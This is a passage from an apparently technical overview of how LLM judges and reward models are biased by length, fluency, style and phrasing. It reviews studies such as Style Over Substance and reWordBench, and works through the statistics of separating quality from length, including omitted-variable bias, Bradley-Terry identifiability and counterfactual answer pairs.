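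Readability formulas combine the lengths of sentences and words. The Flesch reading ease score, one of the best known, is

$$206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}},$$

and a higher score means an easier text. The formula captures how demanding the vocabulary and sentences are likely to be. It ignores word order, so shuffling the words within every sentence leaves the score unchanged. It also penalizes an answer for using the technical terms that a question calls for. In the French arena votes, formulas of this kind added little to the prediction of which answer won.

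A language model assigns a probability to each token given the text before it, and fluent text tends to receive higher probabilities. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, use the average surprise per token:

$$\text{surprise}(y \mid x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}),$$

where x is the prompt and y is an answer of T tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A surprise of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 14% per token, and 4 nats to about 2%.

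This measurement responds to grammar, word choice and word order together, but it also depends on choices unrelated to fluency. Nik Khah and Bahreini at first scored stories without their prompts. The opening tokens of any text are hard to predict without context, and a short text has few later tokens to bring the average down, so a one-word story, "Silence", scored 6.2 nats. Putting the prompt in front fixed the problem. Adding up the surprise instead of averaging it causes a different error. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) points out that longer sequences naturally have lower total probability, so the total mixes fluency with length.

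The result also depends on which language model does the scoring. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), language models judged answers from their own model family and from other families. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest, so the judge assigned about twice as much probability to a typical token from its own family. A probability score therefore partly measures how closely an answer resembles the scoring model's writing.

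The following invented example shows how the measurements can disagree. A user asks which planet is the hottest.

- Answer A is "Mercury is the hottest planet because it orbits closest to the Sun and receives the most intense radiation." It is fluent but false.
- Answer B is "Is Venus. Thick air keep heat in." It is clumsy but true.

Suppose that each word and full stop is one token, and that a language model's average surprisal is 2 nats per token for A and 4 for B.

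| Measurement | Answer A | Answer B | More fluent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical errors | 0 | 2 | A |
| Flesch reading ease | 48 | 107 | B |
| Average surprise per token | 2 | 4 | A |
| Total surprise | 38 | 36 | B |

A judge who chose answer A for its grammar would appear to like fluency by one measurement and dislike it by another. None of the measurements shows whether the answer is true.

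### Answers with deliberate flaws

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) compared the penalties for bad grammar and false statements by inserting each into answers. GPT-4 answered 40 general questions in six ways: correctly, with one minor factual error, with several minor ones, with several major ones, correctly but as an advanced learner of English who makes spelling mistakes, and correctly but as an intermediate learner who makes grammatical ones. Some major errors were blatant, such as recommending ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. GPT-4 wrote each kind of answer at about 100 words and at about 50, for 12 settings in total. The researchers checked the answers by hand and edited those that lacked the intended flaw.

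Four kinds of judge compared the answers: 377 crowdworkers in the United States, 20 experts with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1. Covering every pair of settings on every question in both orders took 5,280 comparisons. The experts judged a sample of 200.

Wu and Aji converted the choices into ratings using Elo, the rating system used in chess. Elo uses the Bradley-Terry formula, scaled so that 174 points equal one unit of log-odds. The table shows how many points lower answers with each flaw rated than a correct 100-word answer.

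| Flaw | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors | 50 | 24 | 269 | 194 |
| Grammatical errors | 76 | 54 | 711 | 416 |
| Half the length | 121 | 133 | 386 | 268 |
| One minor factual error | 17 | 25 | 67 | 55 |
| Several minor factual errors | 59 | 138 | 276 | 138 |
| Several major factual errors | 66 | 270 | 621 | 341 |

Wu and Aji's abstract is too broad in stating that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Crowdworkers rated answers with major factual errors (1025) above correct answers with grammatical errors (1015), but a 10-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 51% and could easily be due to chance. With about 880 comparisons per setting, each crowd rating has a standard error of roughly 12 points. Crowdworkers more clearly preferred answers with major factual errors to short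 correct answers (970), a gap that corresponds to a win rate of 58%. Experts rated answers with major factual errors lowest (892), below short correct answers (1029) and correct answers with grammatical errors (1108). GPT-4 and Claude-1 preferred answers with major factual errors to those with grammatical errors, but not to short ones.

The crowdworkers' ratings are close together partly because they chose inconsistently and often declared ties, so ratios are a better way to compare the judges. Grammatical errors lowered ratings 1.1 to 1.2 times as much as major factual errors did when crowdworkers, GPT-4 or Claude-1 judged, but only 0.2 times as much when experts did. The expert figure is uncertain because each setting appeared in only about 33 expert comparisons, which gives a standard error of around 60 points.

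These ratios also depend on how many errors of each kind the answers contained. GPT-4 wrote each version separately, so the ungrammatical answers gave somewhat different advice from the correct ones. The experiment still shows that three of the four kinds of judge penalized bad grammar about as heavily as plainly false advice, which is a mistake if the score is meant to reflect usefulness.

A further experiment collected separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, GPT-4 rated the grammatically flawed answers (1018) well above those with major factual errors (794), the opposite of their order in its overall ranking. But it also rated them 182 points below the correct, well-written answers, although neither set was supposed to contain factual errors. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its accuracy rating by only 42 points. GPT-4's accuracy ratings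 evidently depended partly on fluency, unless the broken grammar had garbled some of the facts. Its truthfulness labels in the regression on helpfulness data may have the same problem.

Wu and Aji tested judges rather than reward models, but their results are relevant to reward models because language models label many preference datasets. Training a reward model on GPT-4's choices would give it strong evidence that correct grammar is preferred.

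### Predictable text

Ungrammatical text is also improbable, so a judge that only preferred familiar word sequences would still penalize grammatical errors. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that language models overrated high-probability texts when judging data descriptions and grammar corrections. *Who Judges Matters* found that adding the answer's probability under the judge to a regression of the judge's choices reduced the weight on answers from the judge's own model family by 61%. Some of the apparent favoritism toward related models may therefore be a preference for predictable text. The paper does not establish whether probability itself influenced the choices, because the same features could make an answer both more predictable and better.

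Nik Khah and Bahreini found much weaker effects in a regression that also included length. They studied two families of language models with 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at successive stages of training. Each judge compared 200 pairs of short stories written by the other family, and the researchers fitted

$$p = a + b\,(\text{difference in surprise}) + c\,(\text{difference in log length}),$$

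where p is the probability that the judge assigned to the first story being better. A negative b means a preference for predictable text. For OLMo-2, b was −0.057 before post-training (the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant) and −0.069 afterwards. For Zephyr, it went from 0.024 to 0.076, in the opposite direction. The stories that OLMo-2 judged differed by 0.40 nats on average, so a weight of −0.057 moved its choice by about 2 percentage points. Training did make the judges more responsive to length.

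The same judges all passed a test that required them to prefer a story to a shuffled copy of its words at least 80% of the time. They responded to a complete loss of fluency but hardly at all to ordinary differences in predictability. A linear weight estimated from well-written answers could likewise miss a large penalty for garbled ones. Predictability may also matter differently in stories than in factual answers, since originality can be a virtue in fiction.

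### Resemblance to particular language models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured familiarity in reward models themselves. They tested five:

- Skywork-Llama-8B, Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B come from one training pipeline applied to three base models. Skywork-Llama-8B led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time.
- AllenAI-Llama-8B comes from the Allen Institute for AI.
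- DeBERTa is an older, smaller reward model from the OpenAssistant project.

The researchers wanted to know whether rewards rise when an answer resembles the writing of one particular language model. They computed each answer's log-probability per byte under ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Dividing by bytes avoids differences in how the models split text into tokens. For language model m, they then subtracted the median of the other nine:

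$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \underset{p \neq m}{\text{median}}\; s_p(y \mid x), \qquad s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}.$$

A positive value means that m finds the answer unusually predictable compared with the other models. Fein and colleagues define model-style sensitivity as the rank correlation between this value and the reward. They calculated it on 4,800 answers that 24 language models wrote in response to 2,400 prompts from real users.

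| Reward model | Mean absolute correlation | Strongest correlation | Share of rank variance at the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 0.27 | 7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.09 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.12 | 0.37 | 14% |
| DeBERTa | 0.10 | −0.23 | 5% |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in reward ranks associated with resemblance to that language model. The average correlations correspond to about 1%. Fein and colleagues give a range of 4% to 16% for individual language models, based on correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.4, but the largest correlation they report is 0.37, which corresponds to 14%. The correlations remained statistically significant with other normalizations, with other panels of models, and with the mean instead of the median.

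These results provide little information about fluency, because subtracting the median removes most of its effect. Suppose an answer has a log-probability per byte of −0.5 under model m and a median of −0.6 under the other models. If typing errors lower both by 0.4, the difference is still 0.1. To measure fluency, an auditor could use the median as a feature and include the difference as a separate feature for style.

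The results fit a preference for text like the training data somewhat better than a simple preference for the reward model's own base model. The latter can't explain why all five reward models, including those built on Llama and DeBERTa, had their strongest positive correlation with the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models learned the styles of the language models that wrote or labelled their training pairs, and they note that Llama, Qwen and Gemma models are common in public preference datasets. They didn't vary the training data to test this. Answers that resemble Qwen2.5's may be common among the preferred answers in training data, but they may also be longer or better. The correlations don't control for length or quality, and they pool answers to different prompts.

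### Length in the same reward models

Fein and colleagues also tested for length bias, using correctness as an independent standard. For grade-school math problems, a small Llama model wrote a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184) and a wordier version of the correct one (477). A reward model without length bias should choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is concise or wordy.

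| Reward model | Concise, original | Verbose, original | Concise, corrected | Verbose, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it usually chose the correct solution when that solution was much longer. The four newer models, however, chose a wrong answer more often when the right one was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues interpret the results as overcorrection. The small model could also have introduced mistakes when it expanded its solutions, which may explain some of the gap.

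The "corrected" columns show the effect of editing the reward models' internal representations. The method has three steps:

1. Record the final-layer activations, the list of numbers from which the reward model computes its score, for many verbose and many concise correct solutions.
2. Subtract the average concise activations from the average verbose ones and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, called a probe.
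3. For any new answer with activations h, replace h with h − (p·h)p, which removes the part that lies along the probe. Then compute the score as usual.

The correction narrowed the gap in every model, though only slightly in Skywork-Llama-8B. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The rank correlation between DeBERTa's rewards and length on that benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In the newer models, the correlation was between 0.27 and 0.47 before the correction and rose slightly after it. These models can therefore give higher scores to longer answers across a varied benchmark while penalizing extra words in a fixed solution.

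In a further test, each reward model chose among 64 answers to the same prompt. On general instructions, the probe reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. The local-regression correction from the previous section, which fits one curve to answers from all prompts, reduced the correlation across prompts from 0.32 to 0.04 but left a correlation of 0.12 within prompts. On math problems, the probe raised the average accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa.

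Fein and colleagues argue that a single probe can't correct for model style, because style is entangled with content. Their separability test partly supports this. A linear classifier distinguished styles less well than it distinguished long from short answers, but removing one direction brought its performance on both tasks close to chance in most models.

### Changing the wording but not the meaning

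Reward models also respond to differences in phrasing between equally fluent answers. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer, the reward models chose it over a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often on average. A probe for hedging removed almost all of this penalty. The added words are grammatical and common, so counting errors would not reveal the preference.

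*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to pairs from RewardBench and checked whether ten leading reward models still scored the better answer higher. Some transformations paraphrased the text or translated it into Spanish and back. Others added typing errors, put spaces around punctuation or appended meaningless phrases. Accuracy dropped substantially across models and transformations, sometimes below chance. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the most accurate one on the original pairs lost its lead after 18 of the 28 transformations.

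Most transformations change both answers in a pair, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show whether a reward model favors fluency. If typing errors lower both scores by 2 points, the ranking stays the same even though the model penalizes errors heavily. If they lower one score by 3 points and the other by 1, the ranking may change. The drop therefore measures how unevenly the scores move. Wu and colleagues also report large changes in the scores of individual answers, which are more useful for estimating a penalty.

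Two of the transformations help distinguish fluency from familiarity. One replaces letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets. A human reader sees the same text, so any change in the score comes from the unfamiliar encoding and not from how well the text reads. The other swaps the answer formats in RewardBench's math questions, where the better solution always happens to put its final answer in a LaTeX box and the worse one puts it under an "Answer" heading. This lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Across the models, the better solutions lost reward and the worse ones gained it. Both formats are easy to read, so this is good evidence of a learned association with a familiar format but no evidence of a fluency bias.

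Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For each answer y and its paraphrase ỹ, they added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

On ordinary chat questions, transforming the text lowered accuracy by an average of 7.9 points, down from 15.3, although the model had trained only on paraphrases. Accuracy on the original questions fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. When the researchers used the new reward model to select or train on answers, a language model judge preferred the results to those from a standard reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. Some of the standard model's sensitivity to wording was apparently unnecessary for recognizing good answers. The judge was the same Llama model that had written the paraphrases, so a different judge would provide stronger evidence.

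## Why comparisons alone cannot separate quality from length

Longer and more polished answers are often better, so the length and fluency weights in the previous sections may partly measure a reward for quality. A short calculation with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a reward model's score equals the quality of the answer and ignores length. Let q be the difference in quality between two answers and x the difference in length, both with variance 1, and let their correlation ρ be 0.5. The reward gap is simply q. An auditor with no measure of quality regresses the gap on length alone and obtains

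$$\frac{\text{Cov}(x, q)}{\text{Var}(x)} = \frac{0.5}{1} = 0.5.$$

The regression reports a substantial length weight for a reward model that gives length no weight at all.

More generally, if the reward gap is bx + gq, a regression on length alone returns

$$b + g\rho.$$

The error gρ is the omitted variable's effect on the score multiplied by how strongly that variable varies with length. According to *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022), statisticians call this result Cochran's formula, after work from 1938, and econometricians call it the omitted-variable bias formula.

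The same error can hide a real reward for length. Suppose the true length weight b is 0.3, g is 1, and quality and length have a correlation of −0.3, as they might in an audit set where long answers tend to ramble. The regression then estimates the length weight as 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so the auditor finds no length weight even though the reward model rewards length.

### Controlling for a noisy measure of quality

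The obvious remedy is to measure quality and add it to the regression, but measurements of quality contain errors. Suppose that a grader reports m = q + e, where e is random noise with variance s². In the first example, where the reward gap equals q, the weights on length and measured quality must satisfy

$$w_x + \rho\, w_m = \rho, \qquad \rho\, w_x + (1+s^2)\, w_m = 1.$$

Solving for the length weight gives

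$$w_x = \frac{s^2 \rho}{1 + s^2 - \rho^2}.$$

The table shows this weight for ρ = 0.5. Reliability is the share of the measurement's variance that comes from true quality.

| Noise variance s² | Reliability | Length weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.29 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.42 |
| No measure of quality | – | 0.50 |

When the noise in measured quality varies as much as quality itself, controlling for measured quality removes less than half of the error in the length weight. Among pairs with equal measured quality, the longer answer still tends to be better, and this remaining difference inflates the length weight. Faulty truthfulness labels can inflate the weight on grammar in the same way.

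*The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) derives a more general version, where the error depends on the confounder's effect on the outcome, the noise in its measurement, and the collinearity between the measurement and the variable of interest. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found in simulations that a noisy control removed part of the bias and that the rest did not shrink as the sample grew.

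*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with 120 simulated summer days on which hot weather increases both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 40%, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions, the link remained statistically significant 92% of the time after controlling for heat ratings. In an audit, ice cream sales correspond to length, deaths to reward and temperature to quality.

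Large audit sets make such false findings more likely, because the error in the estimated length weight stays the same size while its confidence interval shrinks. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's cases, with 30,000 observations, correlations of only 0.2 and a reliability of 80%, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gave them 25% of the time. They recommend structural equation models, which include the measurement error explicitly. In the example above, an auditor who knew that s² was 1 could subtract it from the variance of the measured quality and get the correct length weight, zero. Scores from two graders with independent errors would be enough to estimate s², because the covariance between their scores equals the variance of true quality.

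Auditors often use language models as graders, and these graders' errors may not be independent. *Regression with Many Generated Controls* (2026) treats generated controls as noisy, possibly corrupted measurements that depend on the model, prompt or persona behind them. Averaging four scores with independent errors would cut the noise variance from 1 to 0.25 and the length weight from 0.29 to 0.13. But four scores from one language model probably share some errors, which averaging would not remove.

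Grading errors that vary with length can even reverse the result. If a grader favors long answers and reports q + 0.2x, where q is quality and x is length, then q equals the grader's score minus 0.2x. A regression that controls for the grader's score therefore gives length a weight of −0.2, and a reward model that ignores length appears to penalize it.

### One quality term per answer

Another approach is to compare each answer many times and let the votes estimate its quality. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied whether this works for language models that judge pairs of answers. They examined the bias-aware Bradley-Terry model, which adds features to the usual quality terms:

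$$P(a \text{ chosen over } b) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big).$$

Here θ is an answer's quality, x is a feature such as length, c is the bias coefficient on that feature, and κ is the advantage an answer gets from being seen first by the judge. Analysts hope to estimate c and then rank the answers by θ alone.

The votes can't determine c, however many there are. To prove this, pick any number δ, replace every θᵢ with θᵢ + δxᵢ, and replace c with c − δ. Two parts of the expression inside the logistic function change:

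$$\text{change in quality gap} = \delta\,(x_a - x_b), \qquad \text{change in bias term} = -\delta\,(x_a - x_b).$$

The two changes cancel in every comparison, so every possible set of votes is as likely as before. For each answer, the votes determine only its apparent quality, φ = θ + cx, up to a constant shared by all answers. They also determine the position bias, κ, if the judge sees pairs in both orders. *BayesJudge* (2026) shows that with a single order, position bias is confounded with a preference for the answer itself.

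An invented example with four answers shows the consequences. A and C are elaborated (x = 1), and B and D are terse (x = 0).

| Answer | Apparent quality φ | Quality if c = 0 | Quality if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (elaborated) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B (terse) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C (elaborated) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| D (terse) | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

If c is 0, the judge is unbiased and A is the best answer, but if c is 1, the judge rewards elaboration and B is the best answer. Without position bias, A beats B 62% of the time under both explanations, and the probabilities for all the other pairs match too. So you could not tell which answer is better even from a perfect record of the judge's preferences.

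Comparing how well the models fit the votes doesn't help either. Dong, Han and colleagues (2024) prove in *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates* that adding features with fixed values for each item leaves the maximum likelihood unchanged. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that statisticians have long known about this kind of problem, which also arises in panel data when every person has a separate baseline. But they argue that people who try to remove bias from language-model judges have overlooked it.

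### How a prior determines the split

Software can still return a single value of c if the analyst supplies a prior. Xu and colleagues use normal priors centered on zero, with variance 1/λ for each quality term and τ² for c. Among all the explanations that fit the votes equally well, the most probable one minimizes

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \theta_i^2 + \frac{c^2}{2\tau^2}, \qquad \theta_i = \phi_i - c\,x_i + \text{constant}.$$

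This is a regression of apparent quality on the feature, with a penalty on large coefficients. If the votes have determined φ for N answers, the solution is

$$\hat c = \frac{\lambda N\, \text{Cov}(\phi, x)}{\lambda N\, \text{Var}(x) + 1/\tau^2}.$$

In the example, elaborated answers have an average apparent quality of 1.25 and terse ones 0.25. With λ = 1 and 1/τ² = 0.1, the settings Xu and colleagues use, c is 1/1.1 = 0.91, so nearly all of this difference counts as bias and B ranks first. A tighter prior on c, with 1/τ² = 10, gives c = 1/11 = 0.09 and puts A first, even though the judge's votes are the same.

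The looser prior amounts to assuming that quality is uncorrelated with elaboration. Fan, Hou and Yu (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates*, impose the same condition as an explicit constraint, which would make c exactly 1 here. They interpret the remaining scores as the part that the features can't explain, which is sound, but those scores measure quality only if quality is uncorrelated with the features. When longer answers are better on average, this constraint moves the improvement from the quality estimate to the bias estimate.

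### When the assumption helps and when it hurts

Xu and colleagues first tested the correction on answers that satisfied the assumption. They wrote sets of 30 overviews of the Moon, each with six statements, and defined quality as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. Half of the answers followed each statement with an authoritative-sounding clause that added no information. The researchers assigned these clauses almost independently of quality. Fifteen language models compared pairs of answers in both orders. Recall is the share of the five fully correct answers that reached the top five.

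| Judge | Estimated c | Recall without correction | Recall with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.78 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 1.45 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The correction raised recall by 0.20 to 0.32 for the five judges that were competent but clearly biased. The gains were statistically significant for Llama and Qwen, which judged ten sets each. The other three judged too few sets for the test to detect an effect. Simply regressing the uncorrected scores on length and keeping the residuals worked equally well, as expected from the formula for c.

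Less capable judges tended to be more biased. Across 14 judges, the rank correlation between uncorrected recall and the gain from correction was −0.84, though this is partly because a judge with perfect recall can't improve. Evidence for the strongest judges is limited, since Claude Opus 4.8 judged only one set and GPT-5.1 three. The fifteenth judge, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, found only 12% of the best answers and preferred terse responses, so weak judges don't always prefer elaborate answers.

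A model can strongly prefer elaborated answers without preferring length itself. GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated answer in every pair with equal content, but it penalized answers padded with obvious filler. Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias is toward apparent substance. An audit that used only token counts would not separate these two effects.

The correction becomes harmful when quality and the feature are strongly correlated. In simulations, Xu and colleagues raised this correlation until the corrected rankings were worse than the uncorrected ones. The threshold depended mainly on the number of answers and the size of the true bias, and ranged from 0.22 with a weak bias of 0.5 to 0.60 with a strong bias of 3. A strongly biased judge distorts the uncorrected ranking more, so the correction can remove more real quality before it makes the ranking worse overall. Neither figure is a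 safe cutoff for another dataset, and an auditor without a measure of quality couldn't calculate the correlation anyway.

LLMBar contains human-labelled pairs of answers, some designed to make the worse answer superficially attractive. In one group of these, the better answer was longer in 13% of pairs, but GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer in 40%. Adjusting for length and formatting raised its agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86%. In LLMBar's natural pairs, where GPT-4o-mini and the human labels favored longer answers about equally often, the adjustment changed agreement only from 94% to 93%. These adjustments were fitted to the human labels, so the results don't show that a judge's votes alone can identify a bias.

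On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human scores, longer summaries tended to score higher, and the correction reduced recall from 0.52 to 0.43. It also reduced recall on Nectar, from 0.58 to 0.52, but GPT-4 supplied the rankings for that dataset. GPT-4 rewards detail, so the corrected ranking could have been better than the GPT-4 ranking used to assess it.

### Checking the correction against trusted labels

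A small set of trusted labels can show whether a correction is likely to help. Xu and colleagues propose comparing the corrected and uncorrected rankings with these labels, and using the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with the labels at least as well as the uncorrected one. They simulated 6,000 of these decisions for each number of labels by repeatedly drawing labels from 60 sets of answers.

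With five labels, the check approved a harmful correction twice in the 6,000 decisions. With ten or more it never did, but 60 sets are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 6% of sets. The check approved only 34% of useful corrections with 10 labels and 59% with 40. With 40 labels, average recall was 0.76, while always applying the correction would have given 0.85.

The check tests whether a correction improves a particular ranking, but it doesn't estimate c. A correction that removes twice the true bias could still pass if the uncorrected ranking were worse. The labels also have to come from a source that doesn't share the judge's preference. Hurried annotators who reward the appearance of thoroughness, for example, would tend to reject a correction for that preference.

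### Showing the same content in two forms

Xu and colleagues also changed the comparisons so that the votes could determine c. In their paired-rendering design, each text appears in a terse and an elaborated version, and both versions share one quality term. When a judge compares the two, the quality terms cancel:

$$P(\text{elaborated chosen}) = \sigma(c \pm \kappa),$$

with a plus sign when the elaborated version comes first and a minus sign when it comes second. Suppose a judge chooses the elaborated version 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, so c is their average, 0.90, and κ is half their difference, 0.49. The earlier proof no longer works, because adding δ to the quality of the elaborated version but not the terse one would break the requirement that they share a term.

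Four open-weight language models judged 48 sets of paired texts. For each set, the researchers fixed c at several values within one unit of its estimate, refitted all the other parameters, and recorded the log-likelihood. The difference between the highest and lowest log-likelihoods measures how much information the votes contain about c.

| Texts, each in two versions | Separate quality term for each version | Shared quality term for both versions |
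|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0000 nats | 10.8 nats |
| 15 | 0.0000 nats | 30.8 nats |
| 25 | 0.0000 nats | 75.3 nats |
| 40 | 0.0000 nats | 172.7 nats |

With separate terms, the likelihood was flat in all 48 sets, even though the largest had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. The proof guarantees this result, so the experiment only confirms the calculation. With shared terms, even eight texts were informative. A difference of 10.8 nats means the best value of c made the votes about 49,000 times as likely as the worst.

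Using one quality term for both versions assumes that elaboration adds no quality. If elaboration improved an answer by v, the judge's log-odds would shift by c + v, and the regression would attribute the whole shift to bias. Xu and colleagues could defend the assumption because they added clauses with no content and measured quality by counting true and false statements. The assumption would be less plausible if the longer version contained a useful example or explained an unfamiliar term.

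### What this means for three kinds of regression

The proof applies only to regressions with a separate quality term for every answer. Most of the earlier regressions had no such terms, and their length weights are identified but can still be biased.

| Regression | Can the data determine a length weight? | Quality that the weight may include |
|---|---|---|
| No quality term | Yes, unless other features determine length exactly | Any unmeasured quality that varies with length |
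| One term per source model | Yes, if answer lengths vary enough between comparisons | Differences in quality among each model's own answers |
| One term per answer | No | An assumption decides how much counts as quality |

Suppose a reward model scores only quality, and that half of the variation in length is between source models and half is among each source model's own answers. One extra unit of length goes with 0.8 extra units of quality between source models, but only 0.2 within one. A regression with no quality term gives length a weight of 0.5, the average of the two. Adding one term per source model reduces that weight to 0.2, which is closer to the correct value of 0. With one term per answer instead, every length weight fits the comparisons equally well.

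The length weight can be identified even with a strength term for each source model, because a language model's answers vary in length. Suppose models P, Q and R always write 300, 200 and 100 tokens. Around the loop, P's answer is 100 tokens longer than Q's, Q's is 100 longer than R's, and R's is 200 shorter than P's, so the differences add up to zero. Differences in model strength also add up to zero around any loop, so they can account for the whole effect of length. Now suppose that R writes 50 tokens more than P when those two are compared. The length differences then add up to 250, and no set of strengths can reproduce that pattern. Dong and colleagues show that a loop of this kind is enough to identify the weight on one feature, provided that comparisons link all the models.

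Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, distinguish features that stay fixed for each object from features that vary between comparisons. Length is fixed when the objects are individual answers, but it varies when they are language models, as in LMSYS's style control. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise includes one ability term per language model and a length feature.

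### Testing dependence by editing an answer

A reward model scores an answer's apparent quality directly, without the noise of votes, but its scores still don't separate quality from length. If the score is θ + cx, where θ is the answer's quality and cx is the reward for its length, the auditor would have to recover both terms from one number. Scoring more answers doesn't help, because each new score adds a new unknown quality.

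Unlike a record of past votes, a reward model can score text that the auditor has changed. The auditor can lengthen an answer, score both versions, and subtract one score from the other. This cancels everything the two versions have in common, including quality that the auditor never measured. If adding 50 tokens raises the score by 0.4, those tokens caused the rise. But the auditor can attribute the rise to length only if the edit changed little else, and rewriting is seldom that precise.

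The test can show that the score depends on the added text, but not whether it should. A rise of 0.4 is a mistake if the score is meant to measure accuracy and the added text is authoritative-sounding filler, like the clauses in the Moon answers, but it may be correct if the text supplies a missing step in a proof. Because the rise is the same in both cases, the auditor needs an outside standard, such as a check of the proof, to judge whether it is correct.

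## Comparing human and reward-model preferences on pairs that differ in one feature

People can provide an outside standard for a reward model by judging the same edited answers it scores. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares human and reward-model preferences on five features: length, structure (mainly list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. It uses counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer meant to differ in a single feature, so most unmeasured aspects of quality cancel out when the two are compared.

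### Building and judging the pairs

GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to contain more of one feature, then rewrote that version to contain less of it. The two rewrites form the pair. The researchers left out the original answer because comparing it with a rewrite would also measure the effects of rewriting.

For length, the instructions were to make the answer longer or shorter and change nothing else. For vagueness, GPT-4o first wrote a broad overview that mentioned many aspects of the topic without enough detail, then went deeper into the most relevant aspect in about the same number of words. For structure, the appendix has the instruction for removing agreeable language where the one for removing lists should be, probably by mistake.

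The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they took 78 questions about language-processing research from an existing dataset and generated 22 more. They reasoned that scientific questions need specific answers, so preferring vague ones would be a clear flaw.

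Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the pairs. Their developers had trained all four on the same Skywork preference data. The language models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also judged the pairs. For every feature except vagueness, the researchers recruited 300 people in the United States and United Kingdom through Prolific, an online research platform. Three people judged each pair and could declare a tie, and the majority decided. For vagueness, three of the authors judged the pairs.

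### Skew and miscalibration

For pair i, let Δsᵢ be the reward model's score for the version with more of the feature minus its score for the other version. Let hᵢ be 1 if most people chose the version with more of the feature, and 0 otherwise. The study's two measures are

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0], \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|.$$

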